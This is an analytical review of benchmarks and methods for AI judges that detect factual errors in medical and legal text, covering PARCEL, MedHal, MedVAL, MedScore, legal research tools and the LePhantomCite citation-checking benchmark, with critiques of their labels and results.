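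Gemini 3 Flash may have written claims it later judged. Demir and Canbaz name it as the model that extracted the parentheticals, but refer only to "the model" when describing how they generated the supported claims. If this was also Gemini, its score could be too high. Its own phrasing would be easy for it to interpret, and if it misread a decision while writing a supported claim, it might misread it in the same way while judging. Demir and Canbaz do not report having lawyers review the labels, which could have caught such errors. But the overall result does not depend on Gemini, because Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 come from other developers and scored only two or three points lower.

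PARCEL's mix of claims is also far from normal practice. Three quarters are unsupported, whereas Demir and Canbaz note that lawyers overwhelmingly cite cases that do support their claims. Gemini 3 Flash recognized at least 99.5% of the supported claims, so it would still be useful at a realistic base rate if its error rates held. If 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, it would flag about 48 of those and at most five of the others, so about 90% of its flags would be right. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o on MedHallu was 28%.

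Gemini is a newer model, but PARCEL's supported claims are also easier to confirm than MedHallu's correct answers. A model wrote them from the full opinion, so the supporting passage is always there. A practising lawyer's notes may compress a long argument into eight words or describe a case in terms the court never used, and an AI judge might reject many more of them. PARCEL also excludes cases that triggered the generator's safety filters, such as detailed accounts of homicide or sexual violence, so it leaves out part of the criminal law.

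Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several judges, since all seven were wrong on only eight claims. Their figures offer little support for a simple vote. At least four of the seven judges were wrong on 158 claims, or 4.7% of the set, so a majority vote is guaranteed to be right on only 95.3%. Gemini 3 Flash alone was right on about 97%. A vote could be more accurate than that only if the wrong judges often chose different labels from each other.

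PARCEL also gives the AI judge the right court opinion, which someone has to find in practice. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal claims, models with unrestricted web search did worse than models with no search.

### "Leaving the scene"

Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six judges got wrong. Some contained very small alterations. Others were legally accurate but did not appear in the decision, and the judges had accepted them anyway.

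One of these claims describes an "appeal from a criminal conviction involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". In the decision, the court affirms the order and finds enough evidence that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. That provision covers leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured, but the decision never describes the offence in those words. The correct label in PARCEL is therefore "not found", but most AI judges answered "supported".

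Demir and Canbaz call this knowledge leakage, because the AI judges used what they had learned in training to fill a gap in the document. The judges were wrong under the benchmark's rule, but a lawyer might well accept the claim, because the decision identifies the offence by its section number and anyone can look up what that section prohibits.

An AI judge needs some outside knowledge to read a legal opinion. It has to know, for example, that "affirmed" means the appeal failed. The disagreement is over which outside knowledge it may use. A strict rule would make it reject ordinary legal paraphrase, but a judge that relies on its memory of a statute will also accept claims based on an old version of the law, and the opinion will contain nothing to correct it. A law firm could avoid this problem by supplying the text of the statute with the opinion, so that the judge could check the paraphrase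 against it and see any amendment.

Disputed labels of this kind have little effect on PARCEL's overall results. The 27 claims make up 0.8% of the set, so relabelling all of them would change a judge's accuracy by less than one point. They matter more for the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, because it accepted only about 31 of the absent claims. If lawyers would accept even ten of those, about a third of its apparent errors on absent claims would be disagreements about the standard.

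## The view that judges must be trained on the field's own errors

Extra training on medicine did not reliably make the medical models in MedHallu better judges. On the third view, this is unsurprising, because a judge for medicine needs to learn from medical statements labelled as right or wrong, not just from medical text.

"Specialized" can therefore mean either field-tuned or detection-trained. A field-tuned model has had further training on a field's texts or questions, such as research abstracts or exam items. A detection-trained judge has learned from statements labelled correct or wrong, which may come from one field or from general text. Training on a field's texts helps a model with the field's wording, while training on labelled errors can also teach it what the field counts as an error.

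PubMedBERT had both kinds of training when it succeeded on SciFact, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed. A better test would train models with different earlier training on the same labelled medical errors. Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with *MedHal*, a dataset of 828,974 labelled statements.

### How MedHal makes its labels

MedHal has too many statements for experts to label by hand, so it converts existing medical datasets, whose correct answers are already known, into factual and non-factual statements.

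| Material | Source datasets | How a statement becomes false | Statements, true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | MedMCQA, MedQA | A wrong option replaces the right answer | 296,701 |
| Facts extracted from clinical notes | ACM | A fact from another patient's note replaces the right one | 327,568 |
| Summaries of research papers | SumPubMed | A language model alters one sentence | 195,339 |
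| Sentence pairs from clinical notes | MedNLI | The dataset already labels the pair a contradiction | 7,488 |

These published counts add up to slightly less than the stated total. Llama-3.3-70B, a general model from Meta, did the rewriting. It turned an exam question on first-line treatment for type 2 diabetes into a true statement about metformin and a false one about insulin. For a note about a 10-year-old girl, the false statement may give her age as 16, taken from another patient. For the summaries, the model was told to change a number, negate the sentence or use an antonym, so "high-frequency" hearing cells became "low-frequency" ones.

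The exam statements come without a document, which makes them a test of closed-book checking. The other three kinds come with a source text.

Llama-3.3-70B then judged each new statement it had written, and Lamarche and colleagues discarded any statement on which its verdict differed from the label. For the exam and summary items, the model could see the correct answer or original sentence while judging. They also removed exam statements that contained words such as "question" or "however", which often meant that the model had included its reasoning in the statement. The two filters kept 82% of the statements from ACM, whose clinical notes are themselves synthetic, and at least 90% of those from the other rewritten datasets.

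Two of the co-authors, doctoral students in medical fields, reviewed 400 statements, 100 of each kind. One accepted 86.3% of the labels and the other 96.3%, and they gave the same verdict on 86% of the statements. They accepted every label on the summaries, but on average only 84% of those on the exam statements. Many of the rejected labels were for statements that lacked context, such as one that was true at one point in a patient's illness and false at another.

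The recipes used to build MedHal also determine what counts as an error. Nearly all the false statements contradict either the source or medical knowledge. Additions that the source neither supports nor refutes are almost absent, because Lamarche and colleagues dropped the sentence pairs that MedNLI labels neutral. Training on MedHal therefore gives a judge few examples of errors such as an allergy that the patient's record never mentions.

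### Scores on MedHal's own test set

Lamarche and colleagues trained five models of about eight billion parameters each on a version of MedHal with equal shares of exam, extraction and summary items. Two were general models, two were field-tuned, and the fifth was HallOumi-8B, a general judge already trained for detection. Oumi (2025), an AI company, released HallOumi-8B to check text sentence by sentence against supplied documents. For comparison, Lamarche and colleagues also tested another general judge, FaithLens (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), without training it on MedHal.

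The scores below are macro-F1. On a balanced test, a judge that always gave the same verdict would get 0.33.

| Judge | Earlier specialization | Before MedHal training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | Medical texts | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Medical texts | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| HallOumi-8B | General error detection | 0.37 | 0.90 |
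| FaithLens | General error detection | 0.73 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 0.87 | – |

Before MedHal training, both medical models did worse than Llama-3-8B, the model they derive from, which agrees with the MedHallu results. OpenBioLLM also stayed far behind after training, and Lamarche and colleagues attribute this to its extensive medical tuning. But MedLlama had medical tuning too and reached 0.89, so the cause may be how OpenBioLLM's developers trained it.

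HallOumi's 0.37 is harder to explain. Its F1 scores for the two classes were 0.07 and 0.67, which imply that it caught about 4% of the false statements and accepted nearly all the other statements as true. Yet in Oumi's own tests it had a macro-F1 of 77.2%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 69.6%. Lamarche and colleagues suggest that medical training unlocked an ability it already had. HallOumi is meant to be given a document, which MedHal's exam statements lack, but a recall of 4% means that it also missed nearly all the errors in statements that came with one. Unfamiliarity with medicine could produce such a score, but so could a mismatch in format or in how the researchers read its output.

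Without any training on MedHal, Llama-3.3-70B scored within three points of the best of the trained judges. But it had an advantage, because it wrote most of MedHal's statements and helped decide which to keep. Its score would probably be lower on statements that another model had written and filtered. A hospital could still reasonably conclude that a larger general model is an alternative to training a small one, which took Lamarche and colleagues about 100 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

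Differences near the top of the table mean little. If about 9% of the labels are wrong, as the students' review suggests, a judge that was always right would agree with only about 91% of the labels. A trained judge could score higher only by learning to reproduce the labeling errors.

Another experiment helps show whether the models learned medicine or the structure of the test. Lamarche and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on one kind of statement at a time and tested it on the full set. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.79 with the summaries alone, to 0.76 with the exam statements and to 0.75 with the extracted facts. It reached 0.90 only when trained on all of them. If the gain came mainly from familiarity with medicine, any one kind should have produced most of it, because each contains a great deal of medical text. The kinds also require different skills, such as recalling a drug's use or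 comparing a summary with a paper, but the result suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the way each kind of statement was constructed.

### Transfer to three other medical test sets

Tests on data from other sources offer better evidence. Lamarche and colleagues used three sets with human annotations:

- *Visit summaries* (170 statements). Clinical experts labelled statements in summaries that language models had written from conversations between clinicians and patients. The errors are natural, and the sample includes only the severe ones.
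- *Inserted clinical errors* (328 sentences). Medical students had changed the diagnosis, treatment or another important detail in clinical notes.
- *Discharge summaries* (248 summaries). Medical students marked unsupported or contradicted facts in summaries of patient notes by language models. The judge gives one verdict on the whole summary. The paper's appendix describes this set differently, as summaries of research abstracts that experts had scored, so its exact contents are uncertain.

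The table gives macro-F1 with 95% intervals, before and after MedHal training. Lamarche and colleagues did not calculate intervals for FaithLens.

| Judge | Visit summaries | Inserted clinical errors | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.54 ± 0.07 | 0.91 ± 0.03 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| – after MedHal | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.06 |
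| – after MedHal | 0.63 ± 0.07 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 0.53 ± 0.07 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
| – after MedHal | 0.53 ± 0.07 | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.34 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
| – after MedHal | 0.37 ± 0.07 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.03 |
| HallOumi-8B | 0.44 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.06 |
| – after MedHal | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.05 |
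| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.63 ± 0.07 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| FaithLens | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Lamarche and colleagues conclude that the trained models generalize better than the originals, even though the originals had two worked examples in their prompts and the trained ones had none. The table only partly supports this. Six of the 15 comparisons show gains with no overlap between the intervals, and HallOumi accounts for three of those. Two show losses, also without overlap: MedLlama on the inserted errors and OpenBioLLM on the discharge summaries. The other seven show little change.

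On the discharge summaries, only Llama-3-8B and HallOumi improved with medical training. Qwen3-8B scored 0.65 there without it, above the trained Llama's 0.63. Averaged over the three sets, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.74, the trained Llama 0.71 and the trained HallOumi 0.77. Replacing Llama-3-8B with a newer general model of the same size therefore raised the average slightly more than training it on hundreds of thousands of medical examples did.

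Four of the five models' scores barely changed on the natural errors in visit summaries, although the same training had raised their scores on MedHal's own test by 0.13 to 0.26. Those natural errors matter most to a hospital that uses a language model to write notes, so a large gain on MedHal's test is poor evidence that a judge will do better in practice.

### Learning the field or learning the test

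The scores on the inserted errors are so high partly because of how the researchers built the test. They removed one sentence from each note and asked the judge whether it was factual, given the rest of the note. The false sentences contradict at least two other parts of the note. The true ones are ordinary sentences picked at random, and the remaining text may not mention their content. A judge does well if it flags contradictions and accepts everything else, as MedHal trains it to do.

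In the visit summaries, an error is information that the conversation does not contain or that the summary misinterprets. A judge that flags only contradictions will miss many of these errors. The MedHal training prompt requires the context to support everything in the statement, but almost none of the false examples are merely unsupported. This may explain why MedHal training brought Llama-3-8B close to a perfect score on one set but did not improve its score on the other. If so, the models learned what counts as an error from MedHal's examples rather than from the prompt.

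FaithLens's results fit this explanation. Si and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if it contradicts or misinterprets the document or if the document cannot verify it. They built the judge from Llama-3.1-8B and public general data in two stages:

1. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged each claim against its document and explained its verdict. Si and colleagues kept an example only if the verdict matched the known label, the explanation made the smaller model more confident in that label, and the example helped with at least half of a varied set of other claims. About 28,000 of 52,000 examples remained.
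2. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for a correct verdict and for an explanation that led an untrained Llama-3.1-8B to the correct verdict.

On 12 general tasks, FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4%, compared with 56.3% for its base model and 86.1% for GPT-5.2. Without the filtering, its average was 81.2%. On the natural errors in visit summaries, it scored 0.70, the highest of any judge, without training on labelled medical errors.

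FaithLens's lead is uncertain, because a set of 170 statements typically gives an interval of about ±0.07, wide enough to include the trained HallOumi's 0.64. FaithLens also did badly on the discharge summaries, scoring 0.41. It had learned to judge single claims, but there it had to judge an entire summary against a long record. General training therefore did not make FaithLens reliable across medicine, but on the visit summaries such training was at least as useful as training on MedHal's labelled medical errors.

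HallOumi's results suggest that training on general errors and training on medical errors can add to each other. After the same MedHal training, HallOumi scored 0.64 on the visit summaries and Llama-3-8B scored 0.52. The obvious difference between them is HallOumi's earlier training on general errors, but they may also differ in their base model. Lamarche and colleagues give Llama-3-8B as HallOumi's base, while a third-party model page, PromptLayer's *HallOumi 8B*, lists the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

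A direct test would be to apply MedHal's four recipes to general text, such as encyclopaedia articles and trivia questions, and train Llama-3-8B on the result. If that version did as well on the medical test sets as the MedHal version, the gains would come from practice at detecting hallucinations. If it did clearly worse, labelled medical errors would be worth their cost.

### MedVAL: training without physicians' labels

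*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a method that also trains judges on medical errors without asking physicians to label them. Unlike MedHal, MedVAL has the judge grade how dangerous an error is, from level 1 (no risk) to level 4 (an expert must rewrite the text). Levels 3 and 4 count as unsafe.

To create the training data, GPT-4o writes a medical text, such as a summary of a radiology report, and then a corrupted version. The corruption δ is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, corresponding to the four risk levels. GPT-4o next acts as the judge and estimates the corruption in both versions. Let a be its estimate for the clean version and b its estimate for the corrupted one. The agreement score is

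M = 1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6.

The first two terms in the brackets measure the error in each estimate, and the third measures the error in the difference between them. Their sum is at most 6, so M lies between 0 and 1. Aali and colleagues kept a pair only if M was at least 0.9. Suppose GPT-4o rates the clean version 0. If it rates a corruption of 0.67 as 0.33, M is 0.96 and the pair is kept, but if it rates a corruption of 1 as 0.33, M is 0.85 and the pair is dropped. The filter therefore allows a disagreement of one risk level on the corrupted version, but not two. It kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples, and each smaller model learned to reproduce GPT-4o's ratings.

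Twelve physicians graded the test set, which has 840 outputs from six tasks. Three of the tasks, including translating hospital records into Spanish, were absent from the training data. The generator was told to make errors of random severity in these outputs too, but it often did not follow the instructions, so the set mixes planted and natural errors. The physicians graded the outputs without knowing the instructions. Their agreement was high (0.848 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it was measured on only 90 outputs.

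Across five models, training raised the average F1 for separating safe and unsafe outputs from 66.2% to 82.8%. Most of that increase came from one very weak model, Llama-3.2-3B, which rose from 15.3% to 80.9%. Without it, the average rose only from 78.9% to 83.3%. Recall and false-alarm rates show the effect of training more clearly.

| Judge | Recall, before → after | False-alarm rate, before → after | Recall minus false-alarm rate, before → after |
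|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.09 → 0.92 | 0.04 → 0.44 | 0.05 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 → 0.79 | 0.35 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.19 → 0.17 | 0.59 → 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 → 0.79 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.70 → 0.70 |

The four smaller models got better at separating safe from unsafe text. GPT-4o became less likely to flag text as unsafe, but its accuracy hardly changed (84.6% before, 84.3% after), which is understandable because it was learning from its own ratings. On the finer task of choosing among the four risk levels, GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose from 54.5% to 58.7%, but the gains for the two OpenAI models were not statistically significant.

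Some of the improvement probably comes from using the rating scale better. GPT-4o gained most on the four-level question about medication advice, where its macro-F1 rose from 0.598 to 0.695. For that question, the judge sees a patient's question and an answer but no source. GPT-4o cannot have learned new pharmacology from its own ratings, so it more likely learned where physicians draw the line between levels. Learning the field's standard in this way is useful to a hospital, but a more detailed prompt might achieve some of the same improvement.

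Some of what the small models learned carried over to the three tasks missing from their training. Llama-3.1-8B improved on all three, with its macro-F1 on the simplified radiology reports rising from 0.225 to 0.540. Qwen3-4B improved on two and got worse on the third, summaries of doctor-patient conversations, where its macro-F1 fell from 0.552 to 0.490.

MedVAL's test allows another comparison between the two meanings of specialization. MedGemma-27B, a medically tuned version of Gemma 3-27B, had a macro-F1 of 0.482 on the four risk levels, slightly above Gemma's 0.459. Qwen3-4B, with about a seventh of the parameters, scored 0.527 after MedVAL training. Training on a little over a thousand examples of the judging task raised the score more than training on a large amount of medical text, though a much stronger model, GPT-4o, had rated those examples. When Qwen3-4B learned from its own ratings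 instead, its score rose by only half a percentage point, to 0.433.

Aali and colleagues also tested their trained models on MEDEC, the benchmark that supplied the inserted errors in Lamarche and colleagues' transfer test. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%. Several eight-billion-parameter judges reached 0.98 on the transfer test, which gives the judge one suspect sentence at a time. The metrics and setups differ, but such a large gap suggests that the transfer test is much easier.

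### Adapting how a judge splits claims

A judge can also be adapted to a field without any training. FActScore's developers designed its claim splitting for biographies, but medical advice is full of conditions, instructions and reassurance. When a sentence said that a doctor may refer the patient to a specialist if the tests are rare, FActScore produced the claim "The tests are rare," which the sentence did not assert.

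*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) splits answers into claims using a new prompt with eight worked medical examples and instructions to keep conditions attached, turn commands into statements and drop small talk. One test answer, from an online forum, mentions starvation and laxatives as ways to lose weight, advises against them and adds that quick weight loss is never healthy. FActScore split it into nine claims, including one about what the word "however" signals. VeriScore extracted no claims to check. MedScore produced three claims: that starving oneself is not a healthy method, that laxatives are "mentioned as a method", and that quick weight loss is not healthy.

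MedScore's output is the most usable of the three, but its claim about laxatives omits the advice against them, so a judge could mark the claim true without assessing the medical point. In a hand check of three chatbot answers, 28 of MedScore's 39 claims were valid, compared with 14 of FActScore's 75 and nine of VeriScore's ten. Three answers are too few for a firm ranking. VeriScore was precise but left much unchecked, extracting no claims from 15% of 300 answers.

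MedScore's better splitting did not make it a strong detector in Lamarche and colleagues' tests. When both methods used the same small model for splitting, MedScore had a macro-F1 of 0.54 on MedHal, compared with FActScore's 0.49, but 0.45 on the visit summaries, compared with FActScore's 0.62. The tests mostly used single statements or summaries, while Huang and colleagues designed MedScore for long, conversational answers.

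MedScore's results also depend on the model that checks the claims. When checking claims without a source, GPT-4o accepted 32% of FActScore's claims and OpenBioLLM-70B accepted 84%. Huang and colleagues found that OpenBioLLM tended to call badly formed claims true. The two models still differed on MedScore's better-formed claims, with GPT-4o accepting 70% and OpenBioLLM 95%. The answers were doctors' replies that a language model had expanded. The original replies supported 93% of the claims, so GPT-4o may have rejected many true ones. Since the set contains few known errors, it can't show which model would catch them better.

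### Judges for law

In law, the third view has barely been tested. A short search of papers from 2025 onwards found no judge clearly trained on labelled legal errors, though one may exist. Most of the legal work it found either adapts the instructions or trains the model that writes the answers.

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) is the closest legal counterpart to MedScore. It splits an answer into self-contained pieces of information called "Legal Data Points", judges each for correctness and relevance, and checks for important omissions. Its designers interviewed legal experts about how they assess answers, and report that imitating this process brings the scores closer to the experts' own. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses several general models as judges and gives them a reference solution and instructions for grading against it. It cites earlier work on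 German exam scripts in which a panel of three models agreed with expert marks more closely than its best single member did.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) trains the model that answers legal questions, rather than a judge, to be more accurate. This leaves fewer errors for a judge to catch, but it makes the model no better at checking a brief that someone else wrote. The paper also introduces LegalHalBench, a set of 1,988 questions about Chinese civil and criminal law with reference answers.

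Labelled legal errors are also scarce. *HalluDetect* (2025) provides 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot for consumer complaints, with about four hallucinations in each. Annotators used the HalluDetect system to flag the errors. Any error that both missed would count as correct text, so the test would favour HalluDetect over its competitors. Demir and Canbaz built a larger set of claims for PARCEL, but general judges already label most of them correctly, which leaves little room for training to help.

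Developers could copy MedHal's approach, for example by turning the wrong options in CaseHOLD's multiple-choice questions into false statements of law. The medical results suggest that a judge trained this way would score very well on other statements made from CaseHOLD. Its ability to catch errors in real briefs, such as presenting a dissent as the court's ruling or adding a condition the court never imposed, would depend on whether its training examples included such errors.

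## Do judges lack knowledge or access? The case of legal citations

Unlike the judges in PARCEL, a judge that checks a real brief starts with only a citation and has to find the opinion. It may miss an error because it lacks knowledge. For example, it might mistake a lawyer's argument for the court's ruling, or not know that a later court overruled the case. It may also miss an error because it lacks access, if the opinion is in a paid database. A law firm can fix a lack of access by paying for the database, but fixing a lack of knowledge requires a better model or more training.

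### What a legal citation asserts

US lawyers cite cases in a fixed format. The citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) refers to a decision that begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. The passage the lawyer relies on is on page 767, and the parenthesis gives the court and the year. A lawyer who puts this citation after a quotation or a statement of law makes five claims, and checking each one requires something different.

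| Claim | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| The case exists | An index of decisions |
| It has this name | An index that links names to volumes and pages |
| It contains the quoted words | The text of the opinion |
| The words are on the cited page | A text with the printed page numbers |
| It supports the lawyer's statement | The text, and the ability to interpret it |

The lawyer also implies that the case is still good law, which the opinion alone cannot show. The first four claims mostly require access, while the last also requires legal reading. The kinds of error a judge misses should therefore help show what it lacks.

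### Research tools with full databases

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate the US market for legal databases. Each tool searches its company's own collection and passes the results to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". These tools write answers rather than check them, but their mistakes show what can go wrong when a model has good access to legal sources.

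Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions before the tests, so they could not pick the ones the tools failed. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about a particular jurisdiction or period, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. Legal experts graded every answer by hand because Magesh and colleagues considered automated checking unsuitable. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

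An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that does not support it. For example, an answer that correctly says the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. Refusals and answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
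|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column follows from the others. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only because it often failed to give a complete answer. Westlaw's answers were about 60% longer than Lexis+ AI's, so they had more chances to contain mistakes.

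In most of the published examples, the tools misdescribed real cases. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about repaying fraudulent loans to *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer, it presented a defendant's announcement about its users' intellectual property as the court's ruling. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California decision on vehicle searches, as good law and cited the case that overruled it. A checker that only confirmed that the cited cases exist would pass all three answers.

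To find likely causes of the hallucinations, Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinated answers, and poor retrieval to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, reasoning errors contributed to 28% and poor retrieval to 47%. These attributions are tentative because the tools list the documents they retrieve but not the passages the model receives.

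Poor retrieval can also result from a lack of knowledge. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. The tool had a large collection to search but did not distinguish the two terms. A citation checker avoids much of this problem because the citation identifies the document to retrieve.

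The tests date from spring 2024, although Magesh and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in 2025. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) later tested different products from the same two companies. These products survey the laws of all 50 states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from a worker's benefits. The answer key came from a compilation by attorneys at the US Department of Labor.

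Westlaw's product answered 58% of the questions correctly, and Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly. The published error counts imply that the correct answer was yes for only about 40% of the questions, so always answering no would have scored about 60%. STARA, a research tool from the same Stanford group, scored 83%. It keeps each provision together with its definitions, cross-references and parent sections. All three tools searched state law, so the differences probably come mainly from how they found and interpreted the provisions. Westlaw's product was at some disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to shorten the background to each question.

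The attorneys' compilation was also incomplete. After Afane and colleagues added the provisions that STARA had found and the attorneys had missed, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. They did not review the commercial products' apparent errors in the same way, so those products' scores may be too low.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions. All four scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). This suggests that a specialist product adds little on questions of this kind, but neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part.

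### Fabricated citations in court filings

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations by combining original research with public collections. The number identified has grown each year, though some of the growth may reflect closer scrutiny by courts. The count does not give a base rate, because nobody has counted how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI.

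To estimate how often models fabricate citations, Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They wrote the prompts by working backwards from filings with known fabrications. One prompt asks for an objection to a ruling that a plaintiff must pay court fees. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit. A citation counted as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name.

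The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These rates are lower bounds on citation errors because they leave out citations to real cases that do not support the text.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. An AI judge is less likely to know an obscure case from training, and a free database is less likely to include it.

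### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can find errors in legal citations. It has 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain an error. Of the excerpts, 1,000 come from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. They planted errors in half of these 1,000 excerpts, using five error types drawn from real court cases.

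| Error | How they planted it | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Invent a series of law reports, a volume and a page | "133 S. Ct. 1017" becomes "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 158 |
| Wrong case name | Swap the name, or the volume and page, with those of another real case | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson* | 189 |
| Wrong page reference | Choose another page between the start of the case and the cited page | "at 514" becomes "at 511" | 177 |
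| Misquotation | Replace one or two words with synonyms | "falls within those carveouts" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | 167 |
| Misrepresented content | Change the rule that the case supports | A claim under one constitutional amendment moves to another | 416 |

Language models wrote the other 300 excerpts, each stating a case's main holding, for *Large Legal Fictions*. The original labels counted a statement as sound if two outputs from the same model agreed, and 115 of the 300 met that test. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 in Westlaw and found that 42 were correct. At least 73 of the 115 consistent statements were therefore wrong, so a model that relied on its own consistency would have accepted many false holdings.

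### How the agent checks a citation

Liu and colleagues tested five models with an agent that can search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and search within them. After each action, the agent updates a written list of every citation, quotation and stated holding, marking each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It can take at most 30 steps per excerpt.

One excerpt argues that immediate review of a ruling would not "swallow the final judgment rule" or impose "institutional costs". It cites *Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608–09. With GPT-5 as its model, the agent proceeded as follows:

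1. It looked up the citation in CourtListener with the pages as written and found nothing.
2. It tried 130 S. Ct. 599, the page on which *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* begins, and found the case. The short citation does not include that page, so GPT-5 either recalled it or took it from elsewhere in the excerpt.
3. It opened the opinion and confirmed that both phrases appear there.
4. It left the page reference pending, because CourtListener's copy has no printed page numbers.
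5. At step 28, it searched the web and found a document from a federal rules committee that quotes both phrases with page numbers.
6. It kept the page reference pending and did not flag it.

The committee's document puts "institutional costs" on page 608 but seems to put the other phrase on page 605, so it clearly supports only half of the page reference. GPT-5's knowledge may have helped it past the failed lookup in step 1, but that knowledge could not replace the missing page numbers. Anyone with a paginated copy could have checked the reference by opening page 608.

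### Results with and without access

Liu and colleagues also gave each model the excerpts without any tools. They tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web. The figures below are for the 390 excerpts in the test set, with results without tools to the left of each arrow and results with tools to the right.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
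|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.9% → 40.8% | 58.2% → 84.4% | 45.2% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.9% → 28.9% | 31.5% → 65.0% | 37.4% → 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.9% → 21.1% | 30.7% → 55.1% | 20.0% → 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3% → 16.9% | 43.5% → 66.9% | 32.0% → 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% → 12.0% | 35.1% → 41.1% | 20.7% → 18.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | – → 76.1% | – → 62.8% | – → 68.8% |

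Access to tools raised every model's recall, which supports the view that judges need sources. But it lowered the F1 of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B because both produced more false alarms. Gemini's false alarms rose from about 400 without tools to about 1,030 with them, as calculated from its precision and recall. Searching gave Gemini more evidence, but it also led to more failed searches that Gemini could misinterpret.

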